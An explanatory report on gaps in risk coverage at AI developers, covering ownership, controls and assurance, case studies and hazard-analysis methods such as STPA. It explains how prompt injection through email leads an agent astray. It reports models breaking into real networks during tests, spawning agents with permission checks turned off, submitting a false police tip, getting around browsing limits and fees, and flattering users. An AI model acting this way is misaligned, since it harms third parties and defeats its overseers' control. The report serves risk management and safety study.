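# Gaps in risk coverage at AI developers, and how risk-management frameworks find and close them

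## What is a gap in risk coverage?

A gap in risk coverage is a risk that an organisation's safety work does not adequately address. A gap exists when nobody has listed the risk, nobody clearly owns it, no control works against it, or nobody has checked whether the intended control works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies this idea from corporate risk management to companies that build AI systems. These companies often have several safety teams, and a gap can persist because each team assumes that another is handling the risk.

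Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, which reads a customer's email and sends replies. A stranger can email the customer a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The team that trains the model knows about the attack but assumes that the product team screens incoming mail. The product team also knows about it but assumes that training has taught the model to ignore such instructions. As a result, a stranger's email can still make the agent forward the customer's invoices. Schuett describes the general pattern, in which two teams each wrongly believe that the other is handling a risk. With agents, even more parties could be responsible. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, points out that a harmful action by an agent may implicate the model,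 the author of the prompt, the owner of the tool it used or the manager who approved the action.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case the hidden instructions. The risk it poses combines how likely and how severe the harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this meaning from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. ISO 31000, a more general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so risk can include opportunities.

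The definition people choose affects which risks they write down. Schuett observed in 2023 that risk teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. An organisation's risk register (its list of known risks, with their owners, controls and ratings) can therefore be long and well kept but omit harm to people who never bought the product.

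A control is any measure, technical or organisational, that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, a mail filter is a control, and so is a rule that a person must approve every attachment an AI agent sends. Risk managers call the risk before controls are applied "inherent risk" and the risk that remains afterwards "residual risk".

The risk owner is the named person who must keep a risk within agreed limits and has the authority to do so. An engineer who understands prompt injection but cannot delay a launch does not own that risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assigns ownership to executives who also run the research or product work that creates the risk. These executives delegate narrower duties to operational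 managers.

Assurance is evidence that a control works, provided by someone who did not build or run it. The product team's own tests of its mail filter are useful, but they are not assurance. The Code separates assurance from ownership and from supporting and monitoring the owners, much as the three lines model does in banking.

### Stages of risk management and safety frameworks

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages:

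- **Planning** settles which systems and uses the work will cover, what it should achieve and how much risk is acceptable.
- **Identification** produces a list of risk sources, the events that could follow from them, the existing controls and the possible consequences.
- **Analysis** estimates how likely and how severe those consequences are.
- **Evaluation** compares the estimates with the criteria from the planning stage, so that someone can decide whether the risk is acceptable.
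- **Mitigation** reduces any risk that is too high until it becomes acceptable.

The criteria can be very exact. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model performance that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds are proxies for risk and do not measure it directly. Ziosi and colleagues judge them poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal. The email agent's weakness may be such a risk, since it depends partly on what the product team has built around the model.

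A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Under the Code, a framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for those risks. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, similarly requires a framework to specify internal governance structures, among other things, according to Brookings in *What is California’s AI safety law*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, also has a section on defining responsibilities. Major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry practice before SB 53, according to the page on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from California's Office of Emergency Services.

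However, having a framework does not prove that a developer's risks are covered. A framework concerns severe risks, so the theft of one customer's invoices would probably fall outside it. Even for the risks it includes, naming a responsible person in the framework does not show that they have a control that works.

### Four conditions of coverage

A risk is covered only if it has been listed, someone owns it, a control works against it, and someone independent has checked that control. According to Schuett, gaps can arise because nobody is responsible for a risk, because it is unclear who is, or because the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it. The table includes these causes along with unlisted risks and unchecked controls.

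| Condition | How it fails | In the case of the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is on the list | Nobody has thought of it or written it down | The register has no entry for hidden instructions |
| Someone owns it | Nobody is responsible | The entry exists, but the owner's column is empty |
| Someone owns it | It is unclear who is responsible | The training team and the product team each expect the other to act |
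| A control works | The responsible person lacks expertise, information or time | The owner has a mail filter and no time to update it against new attacks |
| Someone has checked the control | Nobody independent has tested it | Only the people who built the filter have tried to get past it |

Schuett classes blind spots, such as those around diffuse risks, as cases where nobody is responsible. They should be a separate category because the remedy is different. A manager can quickly assign an owner to a listed risk, but someone has to identify an unlisted risk first. Some blind spots arise at the planning stage. Ziosi and colleagues note that when an organisation sets the scope of its risk management, there is no standard way to list a system's dependencies or to say who is responsible for the interfaces between its parts.

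The Code goes a little further than Schuett on the third condition. It requires that the people with assigned responsibilities receive resources including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Computing power matters more at an AI developer than at most companies, because an owner who cannot get computing time may be unable to test the model at all.

The conditions mostly build on one another, but a company can reduce a risk before anybody has listed it. For example, a spam filter that the company bought for other reasons might happen to stop prompt injection. This makes the customer safer, but the engineer who replaces the filter next year has no way of knowing that it also stopped prompt injection.

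### What one gap does to later decisions

According to Schuett, a company can fail to identify a risk that lacks sufficient coverage. It can then judge the total risk acceptable when it is not, and release an unsafe system without enough precautions.

For example, suppose the company will release the email agent only if the chance of serious harm in a year is below 5 in 1,000. The register lists three risks, with residual chances of 1, 2 and 1 in 1,000. For small, independent chances, the total is very close to the sum, so the analysts correctly calculate about 4 in 1,000 for the listed risks, and the company releases the agent. Prompt injection, which is not in the register, adds another 3 in 1,000, so the true chance is about 7 in 1,000, which is above the limit.

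An unchecked control can distort the total even more. Suppose the first of the three listed risks had an inherent chance of 20 in 1,000, and the analysts assumed its control stops 95% of cases, which gave the residual 1 in 1,000. If the control in fact stops only half, the residual chance is 10 in 1,000. The three listed risks then total 13 in 1,000, not counting the missing one.

Understating the total risk also makes the omission harder to find. Under the Code, a developer that finds its risks unacceptable must add safeguards and start again from risk identification. If the understated total seems acceptable, the developer does not have to repeat identification, and only routine monitoring or an incident would reveal the omission.

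### Duplicated work and accepted risk

Duplicated work is in one sense the opposite of a gap. If two teams both build filters for an agent's incoming mail, the company pays twice, but the risk is covered, and the second filter may even be a deliberate backup. Duplication and gaps can also occur together. The same two teams might both screen incoming mail while neither checks what the agent sends out, so the number of teams working on a problem doesn't reliably show whether they have covered it.

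A risk that someone has knowingly accepted can be hard to distinguish from a gap, because the effect on the customer may be identical. ISO 31000 lists acceptance as a way of treating a risk, while Ziosi and colleagues exclude it from mitigation because accepting a risk does not reduce any harm. Acceptance differs from a gap because a person with the authority to decide has compared an estimate of the risk with the agreed criteria and chosen to tolerate what remains. That person can change the decision when the facts change. In practice, the evidence of acceptance is a record with a name, a date and a reason. Without one, it is easy to describe an oversight as an acceptance afterwards. Even with a record, there is still a gap if an executive accepted a chance of 1 in 1,000 by relying on an untested control and the actual chance was 10 in 1,000.

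### How common are gaps?

Schuett considers an objection to the whole argument, which is that gaps may be rare in practice and may concern only minor risks, because companies have found other ways to deal with the big ones. Schuett replies that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, has numerous entries, several of them classed as moderate or severe, and that gaps plausibly contributed to at least some. This reply is fairly weak, because a count of incidents does not show their causes, and an incident can happen even when all four conditions hold, since residual risk is rarely zero. Schuett concedes the point, writing that there seemed to be no public data and that the issue "remains speculative".

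More evidence is available now, but there is still no figure for the share of AI incidents that gaps cause. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) come closest in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They automatically searched the reports of 480 incidents from the database, dated 2020 to 2026, for words that would indicate, for example, monitoring, a response plan or accountability. They found no evidence of accountability structures in 91.5% of cases.

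That number is easy to misread because the database draws on news articles, and a journalist who describes a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to mention who owned the risk inside the company, and little way of finding out. The risk may have had a clear owner even if no article mentioned one. The sample also includes only failures that became public, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for AI systems in general. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But they counted the means of detection as part of the evidence for monitoring, so some of that difference results from how they coded the incidents.

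Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. The main scheme for causes covers technical failures such as skewed training data. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) add that this scheme relies on public information, and that identifying causes more precisely requires information that isn't public. The database was inspired by aviation, where shared records of failures help prevent future ones. In *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of 962 incidents, Richards (2025) accepts that the database has fallen short of that mission.

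Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of production incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This is evidence that controls miss things they should catch, but it covers only one kind of control and doesn't show whether anyone owned the risks. In Iyer's model, coverage worsens as teams rely more on agents, but the model assumes that such teams lack named owners for certain risks, and Iyer states that the results are not observations of real teams.

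To find out whether a gap contributed to an incident, an investigator would need the company's own records, such as the registers of assumed risks, documented safeguards, and approval and escalation routes that Sidhu and colleagues mention. New reporting duties may give governments some of this information. Signatories of the Code must send the EU's AI Office a root cause analysis of each serious incident, including any failure of their safeguards, along with relevant patterns in near misses (events that could have become serious incidents but did not). These reports do not go to the public.

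California's data will be thinner. SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and provides for an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Except in certain cases where a model deceives its own developer, an incident must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold.

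## Why do gaps open when several teams share an AI system?

Outsiders seldom learn enough about an incident to work out who was responsible for what. In the few detailed accounts that companies and public investigators have published, most gaps seem to start with a reasonable decision about how to divide up work.

### How gaps open

Companies can assign safety teams by product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, or by threat, such as fraud or biological weapons. Product teams can miss a threat that crosses products, such as a fraudster who writes messages with the chatbot and builds a fake website with the coding assistant. Threat teams don't cover harms that don't resemble a listed threat. Having both kinds of team helps, but it also creates more boundaries between teams. Five teams form 10 possible pairs, and ten teams form 45. Most pairs probably share no serious risk, but someone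 has to check, and that job may not be assigned to anyone.

A team that does know about a shared risk may assume that another team has acted, as in the case of the email agent. The assumption can last a long time because nothing contradicts it. The training team hears no complaints whether the product team's filter is stopping every malicious email or there is no filter and no attacker has tried yet.

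The same thing can happen between companies. A developer trains the model, an integrator builds a product around it and a deployer puts the product to use, and each may count on a safeguard that another was supposed to provide. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Irregular, an outside company, provided test environments in which Anthropic's Claude models tried to break into fictional computer networks. Anthropic had left off the safeguards it uses on released models to measure what the models could do, so safety depended on keeping the tests sealed off. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, and in six test runs they broke into the real systems of three organisations.

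Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, but did not explain what each company had believed the other was doing. Neither company knew about the open connection until July 2026, when Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every internet path before testing would have helped. It promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new automated monitor that stops a test and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets internet access.

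A separate reviewing team should catch some of these mistakes, but it often works from material that the reviewed team has selected. If the engineers never thought of a hazard, their file contains no test for it and nothing in the file looks wrong, even though nobody has hidden anything. After the July disclosure, Anthropic began assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff doing this work found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. A reviewer who received only the results of the original search would have counted three. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

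Readers of a published safety report depend even more on what the company chooses to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report was faithful to them. The model called the draft largely faithful, but judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents. The model noted its own conflict of interest, and its judgement is not assurance in the strict sense. But an outside reader with only the published text could not have made either criticism.

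Even a good review covers only the system the reviewers saw. Suppose the security team approves an email agent that drafts replies, and six months later the product team lets it send them without asking. The approval is still on file, but it doesn't cover sending. AI products change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one ChatGPT model in about a year. People can also start using an unchanged system in new ways. OpenAI wrote that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

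Finally, reviews may not cover every stage of a model's life. Developers usually organise safety checks around a release, so they can easily leave out what happens before or alongside it. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons work in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report, the filters did not run for the next eleven months on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so anyone checking the logs would have seen no sign of a problem. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out a person seeking help with a weapon.

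The omission began with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, which had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the exchanges, and staff read the most relevant ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic wrote that discovering the omission made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

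Internal use can escape attention in the same way. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes another incident from the August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic was not logging or monitoring that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

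Two more cases from AI companies and two from transport show how these mechanisms combine. All four became public because something went wrong, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not much about how common it is.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

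OpenAI had many tests in place, but none of those it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts spent considerable time talking to each new model, in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Finally, the company ran an A/B test to compare how a small number of real users reacted to the new model with how users reacted to the old one.

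OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not yet made their work part of the launch process. The plan for the expert sessions did not include sycophancy as something to look for, though some of the experts still reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Those deciding on the launch had to weigh these vague reports against good evaluation results and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

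The condition OpenAI most clearly failed to meet was having a working control. Sycophancy was a known risk, and OpenAI had even written a rule against it, but no test could stop a launch because of it. OpenAI did not say whether anybody owned the risk, and it did not mention any confusion between teams. It is therefore only an inference that neither team covered sycophancy because the safety team worried about malicious users and the product team about dissatisfied ones. OpenAI did acknowledge that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it was already tracking, as one would expect if a company organises its safety work around a list of threats.

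The way OpenAI built the update may have mattered too. It usually tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model before launch. Each change in this update had looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, the score used in training that had kept sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal has a weight of 8 out of a total of 10, and three changes each add a new signal with a weight of 2. Any one change alone reduces the main signal's share from 80% to 67%, which might do no visible harm, but all three together reduce it to 50%.

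One of the changes rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes this probably made the model more agreeable, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it was a poor way to detect the problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is the judgement of testers. That addresses the decision that went wrong in April, when testers had doubts but no measurements to weigh against the A/B test results. OpenAI did not say who would have the authority to block a launch on those grounds.

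### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness account about a real unsolved murder. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was in an automated test that required it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a form for tips about the murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

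Anthropic had anticipated some of the ways such a test might go wrong, and had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", in Anthropic's words, which appear in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions were in effect a short hazard list with an item missing. Relying on the model's interpretation of the word "destructive" is not a strong control, even if one could argue that the model was partly at fault for not recognizing that a false murder tip is destructive.

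For ten weeks, neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip. The police website had marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By these dates, detection took 72 days and reporting another nine. Better monitoring would have shortened only the detection time.

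The order in which Anthropic searched its records explains at least part of the 72 days. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search began in July with cybersecurity tests, where models were not supposed to have internet access at all. Anthropic later extended it to tests that gave models internet access on purpose, and looked there for severe incidents before milder ones. The police tip came from a test with intentional access and was a mild case by these standards, so it was due for review near the end. The transcript had existed since July 18, but nobody had read it.

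Two conditions of coverage therefore failed. Anthropic had not listed submitting forms among the things the model must not do, and it had no monitoring that would promptly reveal such an action. The only control that worked was the police website's spam filter, which was presumably meant for junk messages rather than AI models.

It is less clear whether this was also a failure of ownership. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the case in one of four categories of unintended action. In the other three, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee to reach restricted data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic explained most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. This explanation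 leaves open which team was responsible for tests on live websites. The idea that those tests fell between teams is an inference, mainly from the order of the search. Rijo adds that all the findings are Anthropic's own, and that the company did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed.

In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also said it was changing how it trains its models. It extended the search to its internal use of Claude and to training environments with internet access, which were among the stages that the earlier searches had left for later.

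### Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake sharply. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have helped, but Uber turned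 it off whenever its own system was driving so that the two systems would not interfere.

All of this left the human operator as the main safeguard, and the operator was watching a video on a phone. Uber had put two people in each car but removed the second in late 2017, some months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators, but its managers rarely checked the recordings to see how attentive the operators were.

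Each decision had a reason, but each removed something that another decision relied on. A braking delay is easier to defend if an alert person is ready to brake, and having only one operator is easier to defend if the car can brake for itself. The reading that several teams each trusted another is an inference. The NTSB did not describe the case that way, but its findings are close to it. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and ineffective oversight of operators as contributing factors, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised the state of Arizona for insufficient oversight of such testing.

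Every condition of coverage failed to some extent. Uber had not planned for people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and it had no dedicated safety manager responsible for the overall risk. Its remaining control depended on one person's attention, and managers seldom checked that control. Uber suspended its road tests for about nine months. When it resumed them, it put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time. It also removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and began to set up a formal safety management system.

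### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it back up.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The revised version could act on a reading from a single sensor.

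Some staff at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew about the change, but others who needed the information for their decisions did not. *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, found that flight-test staff knew. Key certification engineers, and the people who decided how much training pilots would need, told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents that described the change.

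In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reached a similar conclusion about the certification documents. It found that they did not evaluate MCAS as one complete, integrated function. The analysis was spread over many documents, which made it hard for anyone to judge the function as a whole. The panel states directly that this fragmented assessment was part of the problem.

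The control that failed relied partly on the pilots. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that they would quickly recognise and correct a mistaken activation of MCAS. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but the NTSB found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the tests had simulated only the unwanted movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor failure that might cause it. A real sensor failure also sets off several other warnings at once, which the pilots have to make sense of while the nose keeps dropping. The control had therefore passed a test that was easier than the real emergency. This failure is less obvious than a missing test, because the file contains a genuine test result.

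Boeing revised MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once each time the sensors indicate a problem, and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA required simulator training for pilots before the aircraft could return to service. Boeing also created a central safety organisation and had its engineers report to the company's chief engineer instead of the managers of individual aircraft programmes. In late 2020, the US Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including later changes to them.

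## How do organisations find risks that nobody has listed?

Uber's engineers had not planned for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and Anthropic had not told its model to leave web forms alone. Both hazards seem obvious now, but neither was on anyone's list. Safety engineers have several methods for finding such hazards before they cause harm. The methods start from different information, so they tend to miss different hazards.

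Frontier AI developers may not use many of these methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Developers may do more internally than they publish.

### Taxonomies and checklists

The quickest approach is to start from an existing risk taxonomy, which sorts known kinds of failure into categories. A team notes which of these failures could occur in its own system, and those notes become the first version of its risk register. Under safety failures, for example, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists direct harm, failures that cascade across connected systems, runaway use of computing resources and tool calls that break access limits. A team building an email agent could get through such a list in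 an afternoon.

A checklist can only contain risks its writers already knew about, and it's easy to give a generic list more weight than it deserves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* presents its severity ratings as illustrative judgements about typical high-stakes uses, so a team that copies them into its register has not assessed its own system. A list of things AI agents do wrong also won't prompt a team to look for risks outside the agent's behaviour, such as whether anyone is responsible for updating the mail filter.

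### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a description of a system's parts or the steps in a process. For each one, a team works out how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. The team then scores how severe the effect would be, how probable it is and how hard it would be to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". The output is a table of ranked failures with suggested remedies.

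*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that makes a good test case. Whenever the customer edits the calendar, the agent resolves any clashes and informs the other people involved. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. An FMEA of this agent might include the following rows, with invented failures and scores.

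| Part | How it could fail | Cause | Effect | Severity × probability × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event list | Returns only some of the events | The calendar service times out | The agent overlooks a clash | 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 |
| Email tool | Sends to the wrong address | The contact list is out of date | A stranger reads the message | 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 |
| Event update | Moves the wrong meeting | Two meetings have similar titles | The customer misses a meeting | 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 |
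| Language model | Gives the wrong new time | The model makes a mistake | Colleagues arrive at the wrong time | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 |

The ranking is less precise than it looks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that a frequent, minor failure (probability 8, severity 3) can get the same number as a rare, severe one (probability 3, severity 8) if they are equally hard to detect. People also disagree about the scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, scores from individual staff differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failures.

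The bigger obstacle to finding unlisted risks is that the team considers one part at a time. In Doshi and colleagues' example, the customer adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues, revealing the medical appointment. Taken alone, each tool works correctly. The list of events is accurate, the right meeting is moved, and the email reaches the right people.

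A thoughtful analyst could add a row for a model that reveals private information, and some versions of FMEA for AI encourage this broader thinking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers organisational conditions such as unclear escalation paths, as well as technical failures such as timeouts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example row with alignment training as the part, deception by the model as the failure, and training that rewards tricking human reviewers as the cause. But going through the calendar agent's tools one by one would not lead a team to the leaked appointment, so someone would have to think of it independently.

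### What-if sessions and guide words

In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a facilitator takes a group through the steps of a process and asks what would happen if each step went differently. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) applied SWIFT to a service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One step was to obtain the list of patients for a clinic, so the facilitators asked what would happen if nobody obtained it. The group's answers became a list of risks ranked by severity. The session took two hours, compared with six for a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

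A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is more formal. According to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), a leader and five or six specialists usually carry it out, looking for ways a system could deviate from its design. They apply guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each part of the design. For the calendar agent's emails, "more" might lead someone to suggest that a message could reveal more than colleagues need to know, which is the leak missing from the FMEA table. "Late" might lead someone to suggest that a colleague could learn of the new time after arriving for the old one.

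Both methods depend on the process map and on who takes part. If a step is missing from the map, nobody asks what would happen if it went wrong. HAZOP also requires a clear idea of what each step should do. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) therefore decided against using it to study AI agents, which may choose their own steps and might work against the people overseeing them.

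### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who is also a critic of the usual picture of layered defence. Analysts using STPA treat an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even if no part has broken. A "controller" is anyone or anything that gives commands, so it could be a manager, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. The analysis has four steps:

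1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, "hazard" has a narrower meaning than usual. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
2. They draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
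4. They work out why each unsafe command might occur, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

The diagram includes people and teams as well as software, so the analysts have to examine what passes between them. The table below applies the four questions to a command from the calendar agent and one from the company's safety team. The leaked appointment comes from Doshi and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

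| Way of being unsafe | The agent emails colleagues about a change | The safety team suspends the agent's access to email |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | Colleagues turn up at the old time | The safety team thinks the product team will do it |
| The command itself causes harm | The email reveals a medical appointment | The agent keeps moving meetings but can no longer tell anyone |
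| Wrong time or order | The email goes out before the customer agrees to the change | Approval takes a day, and the agent leaks more appointments |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps emailing after everyone has replied | The team restores access before anyone has fixed the cause |

An FMEA of the agent's tools would probably not cover the safety team. STPA also reveals a hazard that a safety measure creates. Cutting off email stops the leaks but leaves colleagues uninformed.

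Doshi and colleagues used a slightly adapted version of STPA to derive two requirements: notification emails must contain only essential details unless the customer authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell everyone affected by a change. They turned these into exact rules that separate software could enforce whenever the agent used a tool, then tested the rules in a mathematical model of the agent. The checking program quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none among all sequences up to a fixed length when the rules were applied. This is a strong result about the model, but a real product would also depend on correct labels for which information is private.

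The failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can still identify failures that the two requirements don't cover. For example, if the calendar service returns only half of the events, the agent can meet both requirements and leave the customer with two meetings at noon.

STPA has a reputation for being slow, but even a small analysis can be useful. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google itself judged in hindsight that knowing about them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

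### Red teaming and incident reports

The methods so far begin with a description of the system. In red teaming, people attack or misuse the system itself to see what goes wrong. In an open-ended exercise, the testers get access and time but no list of hazards, and they report examples of harmful behaviour. They can find hazards that a diagram would not show, such as an odd phrase that makes an email agent follow a stranger's instructions.

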